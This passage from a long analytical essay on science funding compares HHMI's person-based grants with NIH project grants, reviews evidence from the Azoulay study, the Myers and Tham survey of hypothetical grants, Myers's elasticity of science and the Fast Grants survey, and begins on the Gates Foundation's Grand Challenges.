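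Another recent change has moved NIH away from HHMI's approach by giving officials more say over what scientists study. About half of NIH's institutes used to choose applications mainly by the panels' scores, funding those above a cut-off. Since November 2025 they have had to weigh the scores against the agency's priorities.

### The case for funding people

Supporters of HHMI's approach usually argue that nobody can plan research properly in advance, so a scientist should be able to drop a failing idea without asking permission. Erin O'Shea, then HHMI's chief scientific officer, told The Cancer Letter (2014) that flexible support made it easier to move into new areas, and that this was very difficult on traditional funding.

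Azoulay and colleagues extended Manso's model to show why this freedom should matter even when both grants last equally long. A scientist whose grant funds her rather than a specific project can try a new method in the first of two periods and return to the familiar one if it fails. If the grant funds a project, she has to use the method she proposed in both periods. Suppose again that the familiar method succeeds half the time, and that one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 75%. A scientist who is free to switch should then try the new method if its initial chance is above 40%. For a scientist who can't switch, the new method needs at least a 50% chance, the same as the familiar one, because nothing she learns in the first period can change what she does in the second.

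The difference is less clear in practice. R01 holders routinely spend part of their grants on work outside the funded project, while HHMI investigators apply for R01s to cover costs that HHMI doesn't. Ricón guesses that NIH bases its decisions perhaps 80% on the project, and HHMI perhaps 70% on the person.

A serious argument for ending projects quickly comes from a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping those that show little early promise. Ricón objects that the supply of projects is fixed in the model. Scientists decide what to propose partly by guessing how a funder will treat them, so a funder known for stopping projects early would receive few slow, ambitious proposals. If he is right, the funder's portfolio would look efficient, and the funder would never learn which projects scientists had chosen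 not to propose.

Funding people also means judging them, sometimes on qualities unrelated to their science. Weaver, who judged many candidates at the Rockefeller Foundation, explained to new officers why they should consider personal qualities by telling them about a man who was almost surely the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees. The man didn't bathe, and he swore so violently that most people refused to work with him. He had no students and no job. The story could equally support judging written proposals without meeting the applicants.

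### How the comparison worked

HHMI picks people who are already exceptional, so comparing its investigators with all NIH grantees wouldn't isolate the effect of its funding. HHMI's runners-up would have made a better comparison group, but Azoulay and colleagues had no information on them. They instead compared 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes from charities such as the Pew and Searle trusts. Similar juries of senior scientists had chosen both groups for their promise. The prizes were worth only about a third of an R01 and weren't renewable, so the winners still depended on NIH.

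The groups still weren't equal. Before appointment, the investigators averaged 8.5 papers each in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues used two statistical methods to make the groups more comparable.

They used propensity-score weighting, which meant estimating each scientist's chance of becoming an HHMI investigator from her publications, NIH funding, career stage and similar facts, then giving more weight to the prize winners who looked most like investigators. In one version, a prize winner with a 50% estimated chance counts as one person, and one with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person. They left out four investigators whose records no prize winner could match, and 45 prize winners with almost no chance of appointment. The method works only if the data include everything that affected both HHMI's choice and the scientist's later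 success.

Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. If investigators went from four top papers to seven while prize winners went from three to four, the estimated effect of the appointment would be two papers, the investigators' gain of three minus the prize winners' gain of one. This removes the effect of any advantage that stays constant, such as a fixed difference in talent. It overstates the effect of the appointment if the investigators' output was already rising faster.

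Azoulay and colleagues preferred to combine the two methods, comparing the investigators' change with that of prize winners who had similar records. The estimates vary a lot with the method. Each figure in this table is the percentage by which investigators published more than the comparison group, calculated from the study's published coefficients.

| Method | All papers | Papers in the top 5% by citations | Papers in the top 1% by citations |
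|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of levels, no weighting | 52% | 108% | 162% |
| Comparison of levels, weighted | 25% | 67% | 126% |
| Comparison of changes, no weighting | 19% | 34% | 44% |
| Comparison of changes, weighted (preferred) | 39% | 55% | 97% |

The famous result, which the study's introduction gives as 96%, comes from the last row. It is very imprecise because there are so few investigators, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 23% to 215%. With all four methods, the gap is largest for the most-cited papers, as one would expect if investigators were taking bigger risks.

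The timing also fits the theory. For three years after appointment, investigators published no more papers than their weighted counterparts, and perhaps slightly fewer highly cited ones. They pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder judging their papers at three years would have seen no benefit from the appointments. Some of the eight investigators the economists interviewed waited until their first renewal before branching out, while others started new projects immediately.

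### Hits, flops and new subjects

Scientists who take bigger risks should have more hits and more flops, whereas those who are simply getting better should have more hits and fewer flops. To test whether HHMI had merely picked scientists who were getting better, Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's most-cited and least-cited papers from before the appointment as a personal ceiling and floor, adjusting for year of publication. The investigators later published more papers above their ceilings than the prize winners did, and 35% more below their floors.

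The extra flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem, because investigators published more papers of every kind. Someone who writes more papers will have more flops even if she takes no more risks. In the weighted comparisons of levels, investigators had 31% to 37% more flops and about 25% more papers overall, and the gap between those increases is well within the margin of error. Before any adjustment, both groups averaged about 3.5 flops per scientist. The share of investigators' papers that flopped was therefore probably not noticeably larger. But the share that became great hits was clearly larger, and scientists who were simply improving would be expected to flop less often. Papers are also a poor record of failure, since scientists often abandon failed projects without publishing anything.

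Keywords are a more direct test of whether the scientists changed subjects. The US National Library of Medicine labels papers with terms from a standard list of about 25,000. Azoulay and colleagues measured what share of the terms on each scientist's papers from 1998 to 2006 had appeared on her papers from 1986 to 1994. The average was 8.5% for investigators and 10.4% for prize winners. The difference remained after adjustment, so the investigators seem to have moved further from their old subjects, though both groups had moved far from them.

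The evidence that investigators worked on newer subjects is weaker. On average, the keywords on their papers had entered the literature slightly more recently than those on the prize winners' papers, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the five estimates. Ricón reads the difference as 0.027 years, or about ten days, but the 0.027 may instead be a proportion, like the study's estimates for numbers of papers. With an average keyword age of 23 years, the difference would then be about seven months, which is still small.

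A wider range of journals also cited the investigators' later work. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of broader research. But the wider range could partly result from the investigators' highly cited papers, because more journals are likely to cite a paper with hundreds of citations than a paper with ten.

HHMI investigators applied for about 40% fewer R01s than the prize winners did, and NIH panels gave their applications worse scores. Because the investigators were some of the most successful biologists in the country, Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the panels were marking down exploratory work. They also suggest that people with HHMI money may put less effort into their NIH applications.

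### How much did HHMI cause?

Ricón accepts that HHMI's investigators did better than the prize winners but doubts that the study shows why. His main objection is that the investigators were better to begin with. Over their careers, no prize winner published more than 38 papers in the top 1%, while one investigator published 144. By the study's averages, investigators had about 2.3 times as many such papers as prize winners before the appointment and about 3 times as many afterwards, so most of the gap existed before HHMI funded them.

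A large earlier gap doesn't bias the comparison if the weighting has corrected for it. Ricón thinks it hasn't, because HHMI's reviewers read papers and proposals and could form an impression of the person, while the economists had only counts of publications, grants and a few personal details. Their model of who got appointed scored only 0.16 on a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction. If the rest of HHMI's choice was luck, the low score is harmless and even helpful, since luck creates fair comparisons. But the estimates are too high if HHMI had real insight into who was about to do great work. Azoulay and colleagues reply that similar juries, often including the same people, had picked the prize winners, and that the two groups' earlier work was about equally novel and equally broad in its influence. However, those juries had assessed the prize winners at the very start of their careers,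 while HHMI typically chose people close to tenure, when reviewers had much more evidence to judge them by.

Ricón also suspects that the weighted controls had been lucky. The prize winners whose records matched the investigators' may have included more people whose best work was a fluke, and such people's later work tends to be less successful. Azoulay and colleagues show that the two groups' output followed similar paths before the appointment, but that could also happen if the prize winners had been lucky. The three-year delay is better evidence against luck, because a run of luck should end fairly quickly and the prize winners kept pace for three years before they fell behind.

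He trusts the unweighted comparison of changes more, which puts the increase in top papers at 44%. Azoulay and colleagues probably have the better argument for their preferred method, which compares HHMI investigators with people who had also been doing well. The investigators had done unusually well just before HHMI chose them, so some falling back was likely, and the unweighted method would therefore understate HHMI's effect. But neither figure can rule out that HHMI saw something in its candidates that isn't in the data.

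Even if the appointment did cause much of the improvement, the length and design of the grant may not be the reason. HHMI also gave its investigators far more money than an R01 provides, along with prestige, expert advice and annual meetings with one another. Azoulay and colleagues have a reasonable answer on prestige, since a separate study by Azoulay and two others found that appointment only modestly raised citations to papers the scientist had already published. Their answer on money is much weaker. They acknowledge that, per dollar, investigators published no more papers than NIH grantees. They point out that the evidence about new subjects doesn't depend on the number of papers, but a laboratory with more money can also afford to try more things.

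Better students may also explain some of the difference. The 73 investigators trained 83 people who went on to win the same early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. Adventurous students may well have preferred HHMI laboratories. If so, the appointment would have changed who worked in the laboratory as well as what its head was willing to try.

The study also exaggerates the difference in grant length. It gives the typical R01 as three years, based on grants that began over about three decades up to 2002. Ricón found that fewer than one in ten R01s runs for three years or less, and that such short grants were already uncommon by 2011. The study's estimates are unaffected, because they don't use grant length. But most HHMI investigators in the study started with five-year terms, so if their counterparts held R01s of four or five years, the formal difference in length was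 small. Any effect of HHMI's terms would then have come mainly from the lenient first review, the slow wind-down, the freedom to change course and the money.

HHMI's package probably led this group to produce more outstanding work and to change subject somewhat more. The size of the effect is too uncertain for a funder to plan around a doubling.

### NIH's own experiment with funding people

Since 2004 NIH has run a similar small programme, the Director's Pioneer Award. It pays about $700,000 a year for five years, and applicants submit a short account of their ideas instead of a detailed plan. Ricón describes an evaluation of the 35 scientists who won it between 2004 and 2006. The evaluators compared them with unsuccessful finalists, HHMI investigators, R01 holders with similar records and a random selection of R01 grants. They also had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers for impact and originality,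 so the evaluation did not rely only on citations.

The Pioneers did about as well as the HHMI investigators, and both did better than the finalists and the matched R01 holders. Experts rated the Pioneers' weaker papers about level with the matched group's stronger ones. But the Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers between them, and the same sum spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. The Pioneers' most-cited papers did better than those from the random R01s, but Ricón found no figures for outstanding papers per dollar, the most useful comparison for a funder looking for breakthroughs.

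Finalists should be a better comparison group than any that Azoulay and colleagues had, since they wanted the same award and nearly got it. But the finalists had somewhat fewer citations than the winners before the award, so NIH's selection may explain part of the later gap.

An earlier evaluation surveyed the scientists about their projects. Of 21 Pioneers, seven had changed what they were working on and six thought their project had failed, which suggests that they were using their freedom and taking risks. But 80% of the applicants who missed out pursued their idea at least in part, with other grants or none, including 24% who pursued it completely. The award may therefore have had less influence on which questions scientists tackled than on how far they got. This conclusion depends on other funding being available, as it was in American biomedicine, because a scientist with only one possible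 funder couldn't have done the same.

### Would it work for ordinary researchers?

The HHMI study included only exceptional scientists. The prize winners were among the most promising young biologists in the country, and HHMI looked for people who already had an important paper without their former supervisor's name on it. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to the wider population of scientists. The results may not even apply to HHMI's current investigators, who must have at least seven years' experience as independent faculty. Winning a European Research Council grant was associated with riskier research among early-career scientists but not among established ones.

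The effect on less successful scientists could be larger or smaller than the effect on stars. They have less security, so a lenient first review might free them to try things that a star would have tried anyway. But they may have fewer good ideas they are holding back, and a funder who knows less about them will find it harder to tell an honest failure from a lack of effort.

Even if the proportional effect were the same for average scientists, the return would be much lower. HHMI's investigators averaged about 12.5 papers each in the top 1% after appointment. If the preferred estimate is right, the appointment accounts for about six of those. A scientist who writes 40 papers of average quality can expect 0.4 in the top 1%, so doubling that would add less than half a paper. A funder who cares mainly about breakthroughs therefore has reason to concentrate money on an elite, provided it can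 identify one. NIH, by contrast, has proposed limiting how many project grants a scientist can hold at once. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports comments on the proposal.

Canada's health research agency tried something closer to HHMI's approach on a larger scale. It put about $100 million of its $600 million annual budget into seven-year Foundation Grants, which mainly funded people rather than projects. It then ended the scheme because the money was unequally distributed across sexes, research areas and institutions. Ricón could find no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

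NIH couldn't afford to fund everyone as HHMI does. If it gave $11 million to as many people each year as won R01s in 2025, it would eventually spend about $65 billion a year. Its entire budget is $47.2 billion, according to The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026). Expert feedback would also be hard to extend, because it takes up the time of the scientists best able to give it. Azoulay and colleagues note that a public agency has to spread its money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress, and that a choice of project is easier to defend than a choice of person.

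Other parts of the package would cost much less. NIH could let R01 holders change their projects freely, or give them a more lenient first renewal and two years' notice before their funding ends, though with a fixed budget this would leave less for new applicants. HHMI's investigators received all of these along with the extra money, so their record can't show whether any one would work alone.

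## How researchers respond to longer, larger, freer and targeted grants

HHMI offered its terms together, but Myers and Tham varied a grant's length and size separately by asking professors about hypothetical grants. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has also used NIH's calls for research on set topics to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch subjects. In both studies, it seemed hard to get most researchers to change what they work on. Yet when the founders of Fast Grants, an emergency fund for COVID-19 research, surveyed their grantees, nearly four in five said they would change their research a lot if they could spend their funding however they liked.

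### Imaginary grants with random terms

Myers and Tham note that HHMI and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, have justified longer grants by arguing that they encourage bolder research. Existing grants offer little evidence on this because their designs vary so little. Of 222,041 grants to about 150 large American research institutions between 2000 and 2012, hardly any ran for more than six years, and the median grant was $300,000 over three years. Longer grants were also larger, by about $500,000 for each extra year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of size.

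To separate length from size, Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 professors at these institutions in 2022 and 2023, and analysed the answers of 4,175. Each professor imagined receiving an unexpected grant of $100,000 to $2 million, lasting two to ten years. They could spend the money on any research but couldn't extend the deadline for spending it. From a list of five changes the grant would allow, each then picked the two most important. Of the respondents, 61% chose to enlarge their current projects, 53% to take on riskier projects, 36% to work faster, 33% to pursue projects less related to their current work and 17% to improve accuracy or reliability.

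The table gives the changes that the published estimates imply, in percentage points, compared with the median grant of $300,000 over three years.

| Imaginary grant | Work faster | Riskier projects | New directions | Larger current projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 over 7 years | −4.7 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| $700,000 over 3 years | −2.1 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +2.2 |
| $700,000 over 7 years | −6.9 | +2.5 | −0.7 | +3.7 |
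| $2 million over 10 years | −11.5 | +4.7 | −2.1 | +7.1 |

Longer and larger grants both made professors less interested in speed, which is the clearest result. Myers and Tham infer that much of the racing in science is for money. Larger grants also led more professors to expand what they were already doing. They seemed to move professors away from new directions too, but this is less certain, because among ten comparisons chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in eight. If the effect is real, one possible reason is that new projects need scarce people, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. A small grant would then be enough to try an idea, and a large one would be hard to spend well.

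Longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking among professors as a whole, but the effect differed between those with and without tenure. When the hypothetical grant was about 2.7 times as long, the change in willingness to take risks was roughly ten percentage points greater among tenured professors. Since 59% of the sample had tenure, this implies a rise of about five points for them and a similar fall for everyone else, though the fall may well be noise. A longer grant doesn't postpone an untenured professor's tenure review. Warren Weaver had met the same difficulty in 1938, when young physicists hesitated to enter biophysics because it offered so few permanent jobs.

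This can be reconciled with the evidence from the European Research Council, whose grants seemed to encourage risk only among early-career scientists. That evidence compared people with and without a grant, whereas Myers and Tham compared people with long and short grants. A young scientist might need a grant to try anything risky at all, yet be little more willing to take risks with seven years of funding than with four.

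Myers and Tham call these effects small because a realistic change to a grant, perhaps 15% to 30% in its size or length, would alter the share of professors choosing a strategy by only one or two percentage points. That fairly describes the answers, but the question may hide larger effects. Every professor had to choose exactly two changes, so if a grant made someone bolder in every respect, that would not show up in the answers. For professors who chose "riskier projects", the answers also don't show how much riskier those projects would be.

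The low response rate, about 3%, is less worrying than it seems because respondents had similar publication and funding records to other professors, and the salaries they reported mostly matched public records. Myers and Tham also randomly varied the reminders and rewards for taking part, which helped them check whether reluctant respondents had different preferences. They found little sign that these respondents differed in their preferences between money and time.

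### What an extra year is worth

The same professors also considered an offer from an anonymous donor of a choice between two grants. The shorter one lasted two to five years and came with a stated sum. The longer one lasted six to ten years, and the professor had to name the sum that would make it equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant to a researcher follows this formula:

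value = *α* × *A*^*γ* × *D*^(1 − *γ*)

*A* is the total amount of money, and *D* is the number of years in which the researcher can spend it. *α* accounts for some people valuing grants more than others do. *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much money matters relative to time. A 1% increase in money is worth the same as a 1% increase in length if *γ* is 0.5, and four times as much if *γ* is 0.8. The estimate of *γ* for the full sample was 0.77, and it rose to between 0.78 and 0.85 without the professors who were most willing to give up money.

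With *γ* at 0.8, a professor with the median grant of $300,000 over three years would find a four-year grant equally attractive if it paid $300,000 × (3/4)^0.25, or about $279,000. She would give up about $21,000, or 7% of the grant, for the extra year. The amount grows with the size of the grant. For the average shorter grant in the survey, about $780,000 over three and a half years, an extra year is worth roughly $50,000. With *γ* at 0.5, the professor with the median grant would accept as little as $225,000 over four years.

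This result is less discouraging than it looks for anyone who wants to give scientists more time, because a longer grant in the survey only gives the professor longer to spend the same total. By the formula, our professor would accept $243,000 over seven years in place of her three-year grant. That would cut her annual budget from $100,000 to about $35,000, which wouldn't pay for many assistants. When HHMI adds two years to an appointment, it also adds two years of salary and research costs. The survey therefore measures how much professors value a later spending deadline, which is probably worth much less to them than a longer period of secure funding.

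NIH made a similar offer to real scientists in 2015, when its institute for general medical sciences introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award. These grants lasted about 30% longer than the usual ones but paid 10% to 20% less in total. With *γ* at 0.8, a researcher would accept a cut of only about 6% for that much extra time. Some scientists feared they would have to lay people off, while others welcomed the stability and the freedom to change direction, which the formula leaves out. The estimates from the first part of the survey imply that getting one of these grants instead of an ordinary one would change a professor's chance of choosing a given strategy by about one percentage point.

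Preferences also varied between professors. Myers and Tham combined five characteristics that should make someone care more about money: being older, doing expensive research, relying on grants for salary, tolerating risk and finding it easy to raise funds. The 20% of professors who scored lowest on this combined measure would give up about $71,000 for an extra year, compared with $44,000 for the 20% who scored highest. A funder that offers longer but smaller grants should therefore expect somewhat more cautious applicants, although most such funders want less cautious ones.

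This variation is the main reason Myers and Tham think grant design matters more for who applies than for what grantees do. They may be right, but they didn't observe anyone deciding whether to apply, and the differences in preference aren't enormous. The survey is better evidence that modest changes in design only weakly affect what grantees do than that design strongly affects who applies.

### The cost of changing subject

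Funders can request research on a particular subject. NIH does this through requests for applications, its version of a request for proposals. It typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million per call for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study.

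Myers treated each call as an offer that about 140,000 scientists could accept or ignore. To measure how far each scientist would have to move from their earlier work, he compared the call's text with their publications, using the algorithm that suggests related articles in the US National Library of Medicine's database. The algorithm gives two texts a high score if they share many topics that are rare elsewhere. Among 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, about one in 1,800 led to an application.

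The next step was to estimate how much more likely scientists were to apply when a grant offered more money or its topic was closer to their own work. If a small move away from her usual subject lowers a scientist's chance of applying by as much as an extra $1 million would raise it, the move costs her the equivalent of $1 million.

Generous calls attract more competitors, which discourages scientists from applying. Myers used the similarity between other scientists' work and the call to predict how many competitors each scientist should expect. Accounting for this competition raised the estimated appeal of money by about 70% in one version of the model. Even then, a typical difference in similarity (one standard deviation) had three to six times the effect of a typical difference in money, depending on how he measured similarity.

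The response is concentrated among scientists whose work is already very close to the topic of the call. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. NIH's calls therefore work largely by finding people who were already close to the topic.

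It takes a lot of money to get other scientists to change what they work on. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a plain account of the research, Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change her work by 30%, more than any of NIH's common grants pays. According to an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a one-standard-deviation change would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

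That change is smaller than it sounds. In the example Myers gives, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her next project could be a similar monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, or a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The two options differ by about one standard deviation, and with either she would still be a virologist testing vaccines in monkeys.

NIH pays less than these prices. Its awards under targeted calls were about 9% larger in their first year than ordinary awards in the same research area and year, or 22% larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. A premium this small makes sense if most applicants barely have to change their research. The scientists who pursue targeted grants also seem to be more productive, which Myers thinks may more than offset the extra cost.

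Myers also tested whether winning a grant changed scientists' later work. NIH's institutes have different budgets, so proposals of equal quality can have different chances of funding. Using these differences, he found that winning led scientists to publish more and to write papers closer to the call's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years, not much longer than a typical grant lasts.

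The cost of switching topics probably depends on the field and on what other funding is available. Biomedical scientists often need pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000 each, so switching may be cheaper in fields that require little more than a computer. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls for applications largely to fill gaps in what the agency funds. Scientists may have had good reasons to avoid those topics. If so, some of the apparent cost of switching reflects reluctance to work on those particular topics.

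A more important caveat for a funder with few rivals is that the scientists in this study could ignore any call and propose their own project to NIH instead. Without that alternative, a much smaller sum might be enough to get them to take up a funder's topic, since refusing could leave them with no grant. Weaver's small project grants, which helped to draw chemists towards proteins, are a plausible example. The $4 million estimate therefore doesn't show that a dominant funder has little power over what people study.

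Myers points out that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change fields. Funders nearly always expect the money to produce research, so a scientist has to learn the new field while trying to publish in it. A year of funding for training and equipment might persuade more people to move than a larger grant that requires results from the start.

### Projects that moved further than papers

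Applicants can also change their promises more than their research. In *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues compared European Union health programmes with NIH grants for collaborative research. The European programmes publish calls on topics that reflect political priorities and are redesigned about every seven years. Researchers have more say over the topics of most of the NIH grants in the comparison. The study also included the European Research Council's life science grants as a reference group, since researchers choose their own topics for these grants.

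Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues used a computer program to sort 26,510 projects from 2008 to 2021 into five kinds of research, ranging from basic biology through treatment and diagnosis to public health and the running of health systems. They trained it at first on 50 projects they had classified themselves. Over the period, the EU's projects shifted markedly towards research on diagnosis, whole populations and health systems. The European Research Council's projects and two of the three types of NIH grant stayed mostly in basic biology and changed much less.

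The topics of the papers from the EU projects shifted less than those of the projects themselves, and basic biology remained central to the papers. This may be because scientists described their old work in the language of the new calls. But the gap could exist even if everyone did what they had promised, because laboratory research may yield more papers than a study of hospital management, and applied projects may take longer to publish. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues compared whole programmes instead of following individual scientists, so some of the shift in projects may have come from different people winning the money, as it did with NIH's calls.

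A list of funded projects tends to exaggerate how far a field has moved, so judging a funder's influence means looking at what grantees publish as well as the titles of their grants.

### What Fast Grants recipients said they would do

Economist Tyler Cowen, Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison and bioengineer Patrick Hsu founded Fast Grants in 2020 to speed up research on COVID-19. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* describes how they simplified the application process and used private donations. When they later surveyed the scientists they had funded, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, according to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). The founders conclude that the grant system prevents some of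 the world's best scientists from following their own research agendas.

If the respondents are right, freedom matters a great deal, but the survey is weak evidence for a figure as high as 78%. Only 81 scientists answered, all of them funded by the people who ran it. They had also switched to an urgent new problem at short notice, so they may have been more willing than most scientists to change direction.

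They also seem to have had an unusually heavy fundraising burden. According to Marginal Revolution, 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, while the professors Myers and Tham surveyed spent an average of 9% of their time raising money. People who depend so heavily on grants have more reason to resent the conditions attached to them.

The question was also about funding that was both permanent and unconstrained, so we can't tell from the answers whether freedom or security mattered more. "A lot" could mean anything from dropping a few experiments to leaving the field. It is also easy to say that one would do something different if the rules allowed it. Most of the scientists who missed out on NIH's Pioneer Award pursued their idea at least in part anyway, which suggests that scientists have more freedom than they feel they have.

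However, the Fast Grants survey asked about lifting restrictions on funding, which Myers and Tham did not test. Every grant in their experiment was free of restrictions on topic, and only size and length varied. A scientist could change direction when a funder lifts the restrictions on her money, yet care very little whether the unrestricted grant lasts five years or seven.

### Squaring the surveys with Howard Hughes

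HHMI's record is harder to reconcile with the small effects in the professors' answers. Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment nearly doubled a scientist's output of top papers, while the hypothetical grants shifted most of the professors' choices by a few points. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a scientist who takes only slightly more risk might produce many more top papers if those papers come mainly from her riskiest projects. There are at least three other reasons the results might differ.

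The size of the package probably matters most. HHMI's current support is worth over five times the largest grant in the survey, and it comes with a good chance of renewal. The "realistic" changes that Myers and Tham consider are tiny by comparison. Their imaginary grants also came on top of the professors' other funding. On average, the professors had about $430,000 guaranteed for the next five years and expected to raise another $550,000, so one more grant wouldn't change their prospects the way an HHMI appointment would.

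Selection could explain some of the rest, if HHMI picked people who were about to do exceptional work anyway. HHMI also tended to choose scientists who had tenure or were close to it, the group whose willingness to take risks rose with grant length in the survey. The two studies agree to that extent, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that HHMI's terms would make untenured scientists equally bold.

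The third possibility is that professors can't predict their own behaviour. Someone answering a short questionnaire may not foresee what she would do after five secure years. Hypothetical answers can understate an effect, but they can also exaggerate it, as those in the Fast Grants survey may have done, so the true effect of length isn't necessarily larger than the professors' answers imply.

An experiment with real grants could separate these explanations. A funder would invite a random half of the eligible scientists to apply for three-year grants and the other half to apply for seven-year grants with the same annual budget. After choosing the winners, it would unexpectedly extend the grants of a random half of the three-year winners to seven years. Comparing these scientists with the other three-year winners would show the treatment effect of a longer grant, including the extra money that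 comes with it. Comparing them with the seven-year winners would show the selection effect, because both groups would hold identical grants but would have applied for different ones.

The funder could also give some winners the same total over a longer period, to separate the effect of time from that of money. It could let a random half of each group change their projects freely. It could also ask the winners Myers and Tham's questions at the start, and later compare their answers with what they did. It would have to wait at least five years for results, since HHMI's investigators pulled ahead only after four or five.

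The main obstacle is cost, which Myers and Tham call prohibitive. A funder would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share of scientists who take up a new subject. Giving everyone in one such group four more years of funding at $100,000 a year would cost $156 million. Detecting a two-point difference would take 25 times as many people. Testing freedom, by contrast, would add almost no cost, because NIH already awards thousands of R01s every year and could let a random half of the winners change their projects without asking.

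## The Gates Foundation and grants tied to measured outcomes in global health

In 2003 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation launched Grand Challenges in Global Health, a programme that listed the breakthroughs the foundation wanted and made some of the money depend on progress towards them. NIH's targeted calls, by contrast, name a topic and mostly leave scientists to decide what they hope to find. By the programme's tenth anniversary in 2014, the foundation thought that about one project in five was on track for practical use. The foundation's grants overall also greatly expanded research on the diseases of poor countries. Its malaria grants became so large that a senior official at the World Health Organization (WHO) doubted whether scientists could still review one another's work independently.

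### The case for starting with a goal

Brest (2012), then president of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, argues for outcome-oriented philanthropy, which he also calls strategic philanthropy. The donor sets a clear goal, and donor and grantees follow an evidence-based strategy and track progress so that they can change course if it isn't working. His classic example is the agricultural research that the Rockefeller and Ford foundations funded to raise harvests in poor countries. A funder that takes this approach seriously will sometimes leave a field, as the MacArthur Foundation did when it ended its nuclear security programme early.

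The strategy depends on empirical grounds for expecting an activity to work, which Brest (2010) describes in *The Power of Theories of Change*. One such expectation is that regular visits from nurses help first-time mothers become better parents. Measuring a programme's effect can take years, and until then a funder has to judge whether the theory is sound. Brest argues that confidence in the theory and in the people carrying it out justifies waiting for proof. This is a good answer to the complaint that measurement makes funders impatient, because a funder with no theory can judge a programme only by its early results.

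The approach can also justify risky grants. In *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents*, Brest (2015) wants funders to weigh the benefit of success, its likelihood and the cost. He recalls a critic who was shocked that foundations had spent $500 million on climate campaigns with at best a 5% to 10% chance of success. By Brest's reasoning, spending that much for a 5% chance is worthwhile if success would be worth more than $10 billion.

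Basic research is harder to fit into this scheme because nobody can predict what a university will discover. Brest would relax the demand for clearly defined goals, "but not much". He would have the donor pick an institution with a strong record and let it allocate the money, which is fairly similar to how HHMI treats its investigators.

Kristi Kimball, who worked on education at Hewlett, argued that funders stifle innovation when they back only one approach, partly because a respected funder's grant makes that approach look more legitimate than the others. Brest replied that a single funder can safely specialise as long as funders in aggregate support a variety of promising approaches. They were discussing American schools, which have many funders, far more than malaria research had.

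Other critics think the approach draws money towards whatever is easiest to measure. Brest accepts that this can happen, and admits that Hewlett sometimes gave numerical estimates too much weight in the early 2000s. He advises funders to choose a goal first and then look for ways to measure it. But some goals are much easier to state than others, and this affected Grand Challenges before anyone had measured results.

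### Choosing fourteen roadblocks

Bill Gates announced the programme in January 2003 with $200 million. It was modelled on the mathematician David Hilbert's list of unsolved problems. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus, Klausner and colleagues, 2003) describes how a board of 20 scientists and health experts from 13 countries drew up a similar list. The board advertised for ideas and received 1,048 from 75 countries in under three months. Its executive committee merged similar suggestions, and the full board met for two days in August to choose by consensus. Members asked whether each idea described a distinct obstacle, whether other scientists were already working on it, and whether poor countries could use a solution.

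The final list had 14 challenges, including vaccines that don't need refrigeration, a genetic method of disabling mosquito populations, and a staple crop containing a full range of nutrients. The Gates Foundation had consulted scientists much more widely than Warren Weaver did at the Rockefeller Foundation, but applicants still had to work on one of the 14.

Each challenge had to identify a specific obstacle and the path that removing it would open. Varmus and colleagues acknowledged that this ruled out the broad exploratory research "that usually underlies breakthroughs". It also ruled out building laboratories and training scientists in poor countries. The list leaned heavily towards infectious diseases, partly because they account for the largest gaps in health between rich and poor countries. Varmus and colleagues' second reason was that scientists know what causes these diseases and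 can therefore describe the obstacles more easily. This put poorly understood chronic diseases at a disadvantage, however many people they killed.

### Five-year grants with milestones

Scientists submitted more than 1,500 project ideas. NextBillion's *A new challenge* describes this as unsurprising because the foundation had already announced how much money was available. In June 2005 the funders chose 43, or about 3%. The Gates Foundation's project list reports $450 million from the foundation and another $31.6 million from the Wellcome Trust and Canada's health research agency. Later accounts, including D'Argenio and Tesfagiorgis (2016) in *Decade of Innovation*, report 44 projects.

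The average grant was about $11 million over up to five years. Per year, that was roughly ten times the direct costs of a typical R01. The sums varied widely. A Spanish team working on a nasal vaccine for hepatitis B got $662,000, and a London team working on an HIV vaccine got $19.7 million.

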